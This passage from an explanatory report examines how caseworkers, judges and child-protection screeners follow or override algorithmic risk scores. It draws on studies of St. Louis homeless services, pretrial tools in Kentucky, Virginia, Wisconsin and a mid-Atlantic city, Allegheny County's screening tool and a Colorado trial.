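In the budget model, an official who overrides a recommendation gives up the chance to use that override better later, and this loss rises with the stakes. The paper's main theorem follows from this. If every gain becomes ten times larger, so does the value of saving an override, and the official overrides exactly as often as before. By contrast, a text box takes a fixed effort to fill in, which matters less as the stakes rise. The distribution of gains does change behaviour in the budget model. If a few rare cases offer enormous gains, as when a place in housing averts a safety crisis, the official should save her overrides for them, but if most gains are similar, she may as well use her overrides early.

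The evidence comes from homeless services in St. Louis, where caseworkers sent households either to an emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. After a week with about four more departures from transitional housing than usual (one standard deviation), the odds that a caseworker would move someone down from it to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of moving someone up were 10% higher, but that estimate is not significant at the 5% level. After a similar increase in departures from shelters, the odds of a move down were 16% higher.

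This fits the model, but it would also fit almost any theory in which people use beds when they are available, and Pokharel and Das treat it only as a consistency check. The caseworkers had no quota of overrides. They also had no scoring tool, because the records date from 2008 to 2014, before the city adopted one. Pokharel and Das inferred the "recommendation" by training a short decision tree on the caseworkers' own choices, and counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction. The study is therefore better evidence about how staff use discretion when beds are scarce than about how they respond to software. Monday's cases may be different after a weekend with few staff, so the Monday peak in overrides does not show that caseworkers were using up a new weekly quota.

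### What a duty to give reasons is for

An official who can depart from the recommendation without explanation can also do so for bad reasons. The Dutch grants officers who gave a young woman less money because she could sew might have hesitated if they had had to record that reason for a supervisor. The Polish ministry made a similar argument for its system. Before the reform, about 90% of the unemployed belonged to some priority group, so local staff in effect chose who got the few places. The ministry complained that staff chose arbitrarily, that practice varied between districts, and that offices favored people who would have found work anyway.

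Written reasons also leave a record. If 30 caseworkers in a month explain that the software mistook seasonal work for undeclared income, and someone reads their explanations, the agency has found a fault in the model. A claimant's lawyer or a court can use the explanations too. Mulligan and Bamberger think administrative law should also require agencies to justify design choices that limit their officials' discretion. On that view, an agency would have to justify making caseworkers explain their overrides before it imposed the requirement.

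The benefit of this deterrence depends on which departures it prevents. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, studied the same St. Louis records and found that much of what looked like exceptions to simple rules followed a consistent pattern. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, short decision trees scored 0.76 for shelter placements and 0.87 for transitional housing, while a more complex model scored about 0.95 for both. Households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing stood to gain more from it than randomly chosen households, while those moved down did not stand to lose significantly more.

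That is a qualified point in favour of leaving caseworkers alone. The gains are predictions from a model, and consistent decisions aren't necessarily fair, because a prejudiced official can be consistent. Requiring caseworkers to justify departures would have deterred some of these useful upgrades along with any biased ones.

The decision rule suggests that if every justification takes the same effort, officials will drop the departures they are least sure about. If officials tend to be more confident when they are right, those departures are the least valuable, and losing them does limited damage. But prejudiced officials are often confident. An official who is 90% sure that a claimant is lying because of his accent will fill in the form, and can give "inconsistent account" as the reason, while a colleague with a vague but justified doubt will let the recommendation stand. Stopping the prejudiced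 departure requires someone to read the reasons and be willing to reject them.

The record is also incomplete, because staff explain only their departures. If an official shows selective adherence and overrides recommendations only for claimants she favours, the file will contain a respectable reason for each override. The claimants with a grievance are the others, whose recommendations she accepted without scrutiny, and the file will contain no reasons for those decisions.

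### Reasons for agreeing

Requiring reasons for agreement too would fill that gap. If agreeing takes her effort a, the bar becomes 0.5 + (c − a)/20, which returns to 0.5 when both answers take the same effort. The duty then no longer favours agreeing with the software, but she still has to sign an explanation that someone may check.

Requiring staff to give reasons for agreeing as well as for departing would take time. A caseworker with 40 files a day who spends four minutes on each explanation needs 2 hours and 40 minutes for them, and a Polish counsellor with a five-minute interview could not have done it. Reasons for agreeing are also easier to fake, since the official can copy the factors on the screen. If she does that in ten seconds while explaining a departure still takes four minutes, agreeing remains much quicker even though both choices require reasons.

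Discouraging people from deferring to a recommendation can also make their decisions less accurate. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to sort images with AI recommendations and told them that an evaluator's assessment would help decide who got more work. Some learned that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others learned that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Making switching visible reduced it from 30.5% to 26.2% and lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. These workers took slightly longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch.

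They did this even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy. They seem to have feared mainly that relying on the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. Sorting images for a stranger is very different from deciding benefits, and officials may well fear being accused of ignoring the computer instead. Still, the experiment shows that pressure to disagree with an AI can distort decisions just as pressure to agree can, and that watching people more closely doesn't necessarily make them more careful.

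An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, chosen after the official has decided and regardless of what she decided. That would take the caseworker with 40 files about 16 minutes a day. Because her choice doesn't affect her chance of having to give reasons, the bar stays at 0.5, and the agency gets explanations for both agreements and departures. Sampling a tenth of agreements while still requiring reasons for every departure would lower the bar only from 0.7 to 0.68 when c is 4.

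Under random sampling, most people who lose a benefit would get no explanation. The agency could avoid this problem by requiring reasons for a particular outcome, rather than for departing from the recommendation. New Jersey already does this for detention, where a judge must give written reasons whatever the risk assessment recommends. In the benefits office, a caseworker would have to justify every suspension in writing, whether or not the software agreed with her. If the burden of writing is 4, she would suspend a payment only when she was at least 70% sure it was right, and the recommendation could influence her only by changing how sure she was. This works where one outcome is plainly worse for the person concerned. It is harder to apply to a call about a child, where both an unnecessary investigation and a missed one can do serious harm.

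## What changed when judges were given risk scores?

Judges in New Jersey use a pretrial risk assessment, which estimates how likely a person awaiting trial is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. They must explain why when they depart from a recommendation. A judge usually has a few minutes to choose between releasing the defendant on a promise to return, releasing him with conditions such as regular check-ins, setting money bail, and keeping him in jail. A defendant given money bail goes home only if he pays, so the judge doesn't always know whether he will be released.

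Economists and lawyers have closely studied how these tools work in practice, more so than is usual, because courts record every decision and often assign judges to cases more or less at random. The scores changed what judges decided, but by less than reformers had hoped. In the one place where researchers have separated the effect of the scores from that of the advice attached to them, much of the change came from the advice.

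### One defendant, two matrices

The best-known tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that more than 40 counties use it and that its designers derived its weights from 750,000 observations. The PSA adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, which can be done by hand. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for a possible violent arrest.

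Suppose police have arrested a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year.

| Fact about him | Points for missing court | Points for new arrest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Missed one court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
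| **Total points** | **4** | **7** |
| **Score from 1 to 6** | **4** | **5** |

If he were 23 with the same record, he would have five points for a new arrest instead of seven, and his score would be 4.

The PSA produces the scores, and each jurisdiction draws up a matrix, a grid that assigns a recommendation to each combination of the two scores. The rows below are from the matrices of two invented counties, for defendants who score 4 for risk of missing court.

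| New-arrest score | County A recommends | County B recommends |
|---:|---|---|
| 3 | Release, check in by phone | Release, check in by phone |
| 4 | Release, monthly meetings | Release, weekly meetings |
| 5 | Release, weekly meetings | Detention |
| 6 | Detention | Detention |

Both counties make the same prediction about the shoplifter, but County A releases him and County B keeps him in jail, only because County B requires less risk to justify jail. His age also decides the outcome in County B, which would have released him if he had been 23.

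Real matrices can be fairly lenient. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that had built its own tool, also with two scores from 1 to 6. The tool recommended detention only for defendants with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. It recommended releasing about a quarter of defendants without conditions and the rest with check-ins by phone or in person.

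### Kentucky's lenient recommendation

In Kentucky, legislators attached a recommendation to risk levels that many judges were already hearing. The state's own checklist gave defendants up to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer described each case to a judge over the phone and could mention the risk level but not the points. In June 2011, a new law required officers to include the risk level in the call. It also recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

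About 90% of cases scored below the cut-off of 14, but before the law, judges had released only 32% of defendants without requiring money. As Albright points out, legislators who only wanted to match existing practice would have set the cut-off at 4. Setting it at 2 could have made judges stricter with the same checklist.

The economist Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that the state's risk-score law substantially changed the kind of bail judges set but only slightly raised the share of defendants released from jail. One likely reason is that many defendants who were spared money bail would have paid it. The changes also faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases.

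Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends in different parts of the state. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright studied the bail that judges set under the same law and found that they were more likely to reject the lenient recommendation for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white ones. This resembles selective adherence. It is compatible with Stevenson's result, which concerns who stayed in jail rather than the terms judges set.

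Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law. In the 2025 paper, Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation not to ask for money by comparing low- and moderate-risk cases, which received it, with high-risk cases, which did not. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges did not ask for money rose from 31% by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. Judges therefore still rejected the recommendation in roughly 54% of the cases it covered.

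Some of those 15 points may reflect the other change in the law, since a few judges may have been hearing the risk levels for the first time. Albright therefore also compared cases just below the cut-off with cases just above it. After the law, defendants just below it were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail. They would have had some advantage anyway, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because fewer of them had felony convictions. Both of those things were also true before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14.

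That estimate is slightly too high if some judges hadn't been hearing the risk levels before the law. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 9.9 points after the law and about two points smaller before it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. At the upper cut-off, the "moderate" label then had an effect of at most about 8 points (6.5 divided by 0.8). Because the label was new to judges in about a fifth of cases, it could account for up to 1.6 points of the estimate. Subtracting those leaves 4.6 points, an increase of about 30%. The recommendation by itself therefore raised lenient decisions by between 30% and 40% in these borderline cases.

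Among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. This is perhaps the most convincing evidence, because a judge doesn't need a label to see that such people are low risk.

Albright attributes the effect to blame, since a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can say that she followed the legislature's advice. Here, the fear of blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model works in the defendant's favour. The explanation fits the data, but Albright tests it against only one alternative, that recommendations matter because they inform judges about risk. Judges may also have complied because they felt obliged to respect a statute, or because agreeing saved them from giving a reason. A recommendation from a software vendor might have influenced them less. Still, the study fills a gap left by Hausman's work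 on ICE, where the scoring changed at the same time as the recommendation.

Kentucky also removed judges from some decisions. A separate paper by Albright (2025) evaluates a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. The programme cut their total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For every additional missed court date, defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail. The programme covered only minor cases, so its results don't show what would happen if a state made the 2011 recommendation binding for everyone below the cut-off.

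### Young offenders in Virginia

In 2002, Virginia introduced risk scores statewide for judges sentencing people convicted of felonies, largely to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but it detected no reduction in incarceration or improvement in public safety. The 2019 version of the paper describes a reshuffling, with longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, as judges in Kentucky had.

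These averages cover judges who behaved very differently from one another. *Judging Risk*, by the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the scores, and a survey found that they were quite divided about risk assessment.

According to Stevenson and Doleac, the main pattern in judges' departures from the risk scores was that they gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk suggested. Young people reoffend more than older people, so youth raises a risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. In Stevenson and Doleac's account, this leniency explains at least part of the failure to reduce reoffending.

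Young defendants nevertheless did worse after the scores were introduced. The Washington Informer, reporting on the study, wrote that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up and that their sentences lengthened by 12% relative to older people's. The two findings are consistent if the scores raised young people's sentences and judges offset only part of the increase. Although the tool was meant to keep people out of prison, it seems that some teenagers were imprisoned because of it, and that more would have been if judges had followed it strictly.

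News coverage of the racial results was less consistent. The Washington Informer reported that black defendants had faced longer sentences. *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, a Bacon's Rebellion blog post about the same study, said that Stevenson and Doleac had found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but a relative increase in sentences among the judges who relied on the scores most. If that increase was in black defendants' sentences, as the context implies, both accounts could be right about different groups of judges. The judges who ignored the tool would then have kept the statewide figure down.

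### The outcomes nobody observes

Researchers cannot tell whether a judge was right to detain someone without knowing what that person would have done if released. Courts learn about missed court dates and new arrests only for people whom judges release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome that a prediction is supposed to match.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 get into trouble, a rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Nine of those 70 got into trouble, but the judge kept the other ten in jail. If none of the ten would have gotten into trouble, the algorithm's rate is 9 out of 80, or 11%. If all ten would have, it is 19 out of 80, or 24%. The algorithm could be better or much worse than the judge, and we can't tell which from the court's files.

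The judge may have detained the ten because of something that isn't in the data, such as a threat to a witness. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records would make the algorithm look better than it is. Guessing conservatively doesn't help much. When Angelova and colleagues tried the most and least favourable assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

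Albright's work on the Kentucky recommendation avoids the problem by measuring only the bail that judges set, so it can't show whether their decisions got better. Stevenson's Kentucky study and the Virginia study instead measure total misconduct or reoffending after the change, which requires no guess about any particular person. The problem is also milder in sentencing, since most people who go to prison are eventually released and can then be observed. Comparisons of totals can show that a policy failed to reduce crime, but not which departures from the scores were mistakes.

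### The trial in Dane County

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation, so the two groups of defendants should have been alike on average. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed preliminary data on about 1,900 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The PSA made little overall difference to what judges decided or how defendants behaved. It may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. It had little effect on racial differences.

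A trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect. For a decision that judges make in about a quarter of cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about four percentage points. The trial could therefore rule out a change like the 15 points in Kentucky, but not a change of two or three points. It may also understate the PSA's influence, because a judge who sees the scores in half of her cases may learn to anticipate them in the other half.

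Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues later examined whether the PSA made judges' decisions to require cash bail more accurate, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024). Their method relies on random assignment, which should put the same number of harmless people in each group, even though nobody knows the number.

Imagine 1,000 defendants in each group, with these invented results:

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
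|---|---:|---:|
| Released, got into trouble | 100 | 102 |
| Released, no trouble | 600 | 618 |
| Not released | 300 | 280 |

If N people in each group would have caused no trouble when released, the judge wrongly held N − 600 of them without the PSA and N − 618 with it, which is 18 fewer whatever N is. With the PSA, the judge also released two more people who got into trouble, so the total number of mistakes fell by 16. This assumes that the PSA affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which seems safe because defendants don't behave differently depending on what the judge has read.

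In the trial, the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that making the PSA's recommendations final would have produced worse results than the judge achieved. The recommendations would have unnecessarily required cash bail from non-white defendants more often than from white ones. These estimates are less exact than the comparison of the judge's decisions with and without the PSA, because the trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone.

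### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the mid-Atlantic city. There was no randomized trial, but judges worked in shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. They still responded to the advice, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

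Each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so when a judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those she releases is close to the rate for all defendants below that score. No judge releases quite everyone, so Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. They repeat this at many cut-offs to estimate the misconduct that would have followed if the algorithm had decided alone, at any level of strictness. They then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so that a judge who is merely more lenient than the matrix doesn't count as less accurate.

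About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than if the algorithm had released the same number of people. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and they also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. The published version by Angelova and colleagues gives the same 90% and 10% figures.

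The comparison with random choice is much less certain than the gap between the judges and the algorithm. The defendants whom judges released misbehaved 15.9% of the time, and the extended line gives an estimate of 14.7% for all defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, those figures imply that the people they detained would have misbehaved only about 9% of the time, so judges would have been detaining the safer people. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure could easily be 15.9%, which would make the detained no safer than the released. For the same reason, the 69% has a margin of error of about 28 points in either direction.

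The better judges overrode the algorithm as often as the others did and treated the facts in the score in much the same way, but they used other information differently. The weaker judges were harsher on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more lenient on people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, race, sex and party made no significant difference. The "better" group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%, so it may contain several judges who did do worse.

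Weaker judges also overreacted when someone already on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. After hearing such a case, judges in the weaker group lowered their release rates by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while those in the better group hardly changed theirs. The judge hearing the case had usually not been the one who released that person, and the arrest gave almost no information about the next defendant.

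Money bail accounts for some of the errors. The study counts a defendant as detained if he couldn't pay, even if the judge had expected him to. Neither the algorithm nor the report told judges what a defendant could afford, and the weaker judges set money bail more often. Some judges who appeared to override a recommendation of release had probably set bail that they wrongly thought the defendant could pay.

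These judges also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the defence lawyer added little. Judges who question defendants properly might do better, but they would also have more chances to be misled by a defendant's manner.

### Why Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city differ

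The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as the judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which also depend on how strict the matrix is. If a matrix recommends cash bail more often than the judge would impose it, following it will detain more harmless people, however well the scores rank defendants. If Dane County had relaxed its matrix, the PSA might have performed better with the same predictions.

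The results also depend on the judges. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, enough to see that a minority were good at this. A county with a few judges may have some of that minority, or none.

### Bad predictions or other aims

These results could mean that judges waste a useful tool. Albright cites an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that letting an algorithm make the decisions could cut jail populations by 42% without increasing crime. Nothing close to that happened in Kentucky, Virginia or Dane County, where judges kept the final say. Angelova and colleagues calculate that automatic decisions in the city they studied would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year at the current release rate. Alternatively, because the released defendants were no safer than average, the city could release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, without raising the misconduct rate.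 The second calculation depends on the uncertain 14.7% figure.

On the other reading, judges pursue aims that the score leaves out, so predictive accuracy is the wrong measure of their decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the general case that discretion lets officials balance the vague and conflicting goals of public policy in light of a person's circumstances. Virginia is the clearest example. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because of his age may know that he is likely to reoffend, in which case her leniency is not a prediction error.

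How far this defence applies depends on the law. A sentencing judge may consider blame, proportion and mercy. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, and had been told so explicitly. If they released a man because he had children at home, they were pursuing an aim the law excludes. Some people will think that law too narrow, since a week in jail does more harm to a parent with a job than to someone with neither, and two defendants with the same risk may deserve different treatment for that reason. But changing the law is up to the legislature.

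Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges had other priorities, such as caring far more about violence than about missed court dates. The results barely changed when the researchers counted only violent arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either, since only about a third of them produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and these tended to be the more accurate ones. In every group the researchers examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. These checks would not detect mercy towards people the study can't identify, such as parents or carers.

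Judges can easily abuse the appeal to other aims, because they can call almost any departure from a risk score mercy after the event. One rough test is whether a judge could defend the pattern in open court. Virginia's judges could defend theirs because it follows an old principle and favours the same kind of person each time. A judge who kept a man in jail because a stranger had been arrested for a killing two days earlier would fail this test.

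## What changed when child protection workers were given risk scores?

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they overrode, but research on child protection hotlines is more favorable to staff who depart from a score. After workers were given risk scores, they investigated different families but hardly more of them. In the one trial large enough to measure harm, children seem to have been hospitalized less often, even though workers were no more likely to investigate families with high scores.

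The best-studied tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. The county has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh.

### From the telephone call to the visit

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate allegations of abuse, such as a beating. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, such as a teacher's report that a boy keeps coming to school hungry. These make up about four in five reports and concern neglect, truancy, parents' drug use and similar problems. The tool is used only for these reports.

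A call screener checks the details and looks up the family in a county database, which links earlier child protection reports with records from the courts, the jail and other public services. She then runs the tool. For each child in the household, it estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The first version also predicted further calls to the hotline, but the county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20. The screen display then depends on rules that Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) set out in a summary of research on the tool.

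| Household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score 18–20, at least one child under 16 | "High risk" label, no number | Investigate |
| Highest score 1–12, every child 7 or older | "Low risk" label, no number | Close the case |
| Any other | The highest child's score | None |

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk case, but not to send a low-risk one for investigation. The county says supervisors regularly override the defaults. Investigators never see the score, so it can't directly affect whether they open a case or ask a court to remove a child.

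The county has changed these rules several times. Before October 2019, a family with a highest score of 11 and a youngest child aged 8 had no default. The county then widened the low-risk rule, which made closing the case the default for the same family, even if the prediction stayed the same.

In late 2026 the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use and its score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model predicts court-ordered removal, which is not the same as harm, because a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home or leave a child in an unsafe one.

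HRDAG (2023), a human rights group that analysed the tool with the ACLU, reported that the Justice Department had become concerned about its effect on parents with disabilities. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, reported that an inquiry opened in 2022 had produced no public findings by July 2026. It also reported that the federal government was offering $6 million for states, territories and tribes to pilot predictive tools in child welfare.

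### When the screen showed the wrong score

For part of the tool's first year and a half, some families' scores were wrong. The software's live database queries sometimes returned zero when the true figure was higher, so it could miss a family's history with child protection services. After the county disclosed the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each screener had seen with one recalculated later from the records. The fault allowed a rare test of whether screeners deferred to the scores, because researchers could not ethically have shown them false scores about real children.

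Screeners changed which cases they investigated in response to the tool. At that time, a score of 18 or more for removal from home made investigation the default. Before the launch, screeners investigated 58% of the cases that would have scored this high. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could.

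But staff did not always follow the score. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen flagged for investigation by default, and 57% of those it flagged only because the score was wrong. The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the rate for correct flags must have been somewhat higher.

Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had been following the displayed score, the two rates would have been roughly equal. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited and for 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had good reason to worry about the under-scored families.

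Outside the top band, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable correction of scores that were too high. This may be because callers can easily report something alarming that isn't in the records, but seldom have evidence that a family is safe. Although 57% is still a majority of the mistaken flags, it isn't a rate of wrong decisions, because a family whose correct score was 17 may well have needed a visit.

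When a family's correct score was high enough to make investigation the default, screeners investigated about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when the flag appeared. On its face, this suggests that the flag made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the jump in investigations of such families in the month of the launch. The launch may have changed how carefully screeners read the records, or there may have been too few large errors to show the flag's effect.

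The recalculated scores are also flawed because they sometimes include information that the county entered after the call, such as a change in the alleged perpetrator. An investigation could turn up that information and raise the recalculated score, making the screener look more perceptive than she was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

*Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county's summary of a later evaluation by Stanford researchers, reports a similar shift in who gets investigated. The investigation rate rose by 2 percentage points overall, with more investigations of high-scoring children and fewer of low-scoring ones. The county also opened 20% fewer cases after investigating. But case openings fell by 18% among the abuse reports that the county must investigate whatever the score, so the tool probably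 didn't cause most of the 20% drop.

### Black and white children

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whom the tool placed in its "high" band. They reported that under this policy the county would have investigated 71% of black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, while the decisions of workers using the tool produced a gap of 9 points. County staff then told the researchers that the data contained errors and supplied a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran the full analysis on the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

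| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding holds, but part of the difference arises because the tool alone would have investigated more of these children than the workers did, about 59% compared with 47%. If the county had investigated only the cases with a default to investigate, it would have investigated 32.5% of black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points. A rule that investigated the same share of children as the workers did would therefore probably still have produced a wider gap than theirs.

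The racial gap in workers' decisions was nearly the same before the tool (first row of the table) as after it, so their overrides kept the gap from growing but did not shrink it. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the launch over a longer period, counting reports rather than children. They estimate that the tool cut a racial gap of 10.9 points by 3.3 points. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. Their yearly figures suggest that the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and later widened again. The reduction lasted among high-scoring families. This makes sense because a default to investigate leaves a screener less room to treat two such families differently. Part of the narrowing may also have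 come from investigating more white families. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, investigations of families who qualified for the default rose for both races, and slightly more for white children.

Interviews help explain why workers departed from the scores. Some told Cheng's team they thought the tool gave higher scores to families who had used public services. They would disregard a high score if they believed poverty was the main reason for it. This was partly guesswork, because the screen doesn't show which facts raised the score. According to the county's summary of related interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, staff reran the tool with slightly different details to see what changed the score, and one screener asked a researcher to explain how it worked. Some felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

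*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that a tool meant to improve decisions has made them more complex and left call screeners to correct its biases. Workers elsewhere don't seem to object to such tools on principle, though. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers disagreed with the algorithm because, they said, it put too much weight on the past and took no account of context.

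### A trial with hospital records

None of the Allegheny studies can show whether children were safer, because they mostly measure what the agency did. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records from across Colorado in a randomised trial of a similar tool from the same developers. The trial ran in one large county between November 2020 and March 2022.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For only a random half of households, the software showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. The score came with no threshold, default or recommendation, and teams could ignore it, but according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The analysis covers 4,681 children.

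Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. But children whose teams could see scores went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or roughly one fewer for every 29 children. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children.

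The evidence for this improvement is good but not overwhelming. The fall in the index was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the fall in injuries was not significant (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills had registered the index's six components in advance, but not the index itself. The share of children with extreme values on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. This result is statistically clearer, but Grimon and Mills had not registered that test in advance either.

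They also checked whether teams had made better choices about which families to investigate. Children whose cases were closed without an investigation did better afterwards if the team had seen a score. Nobody investigated those families after that report, so the difference must come largely from which cases the teams chose to close. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of children if the team had seen a score and 6% if it had not.

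The score improved decisions even though staff didn't investigate high-scoring cases more often. Grimon and Mills think it saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. When teams had the score, their meeting notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. The gains were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted teams to think about the family's past.

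The trial also found that, without the score, teams investigated black children with below-average scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. This gap nearly disappeared when teams saw the score. The trial included only 170 black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Differences in hospital harm between racial and income groups also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. Allegheny County's summary, based on an earlier version of the study, marks this reduction as significant. Grimon and Mills have since corrected a software error in their joint test of those differences.

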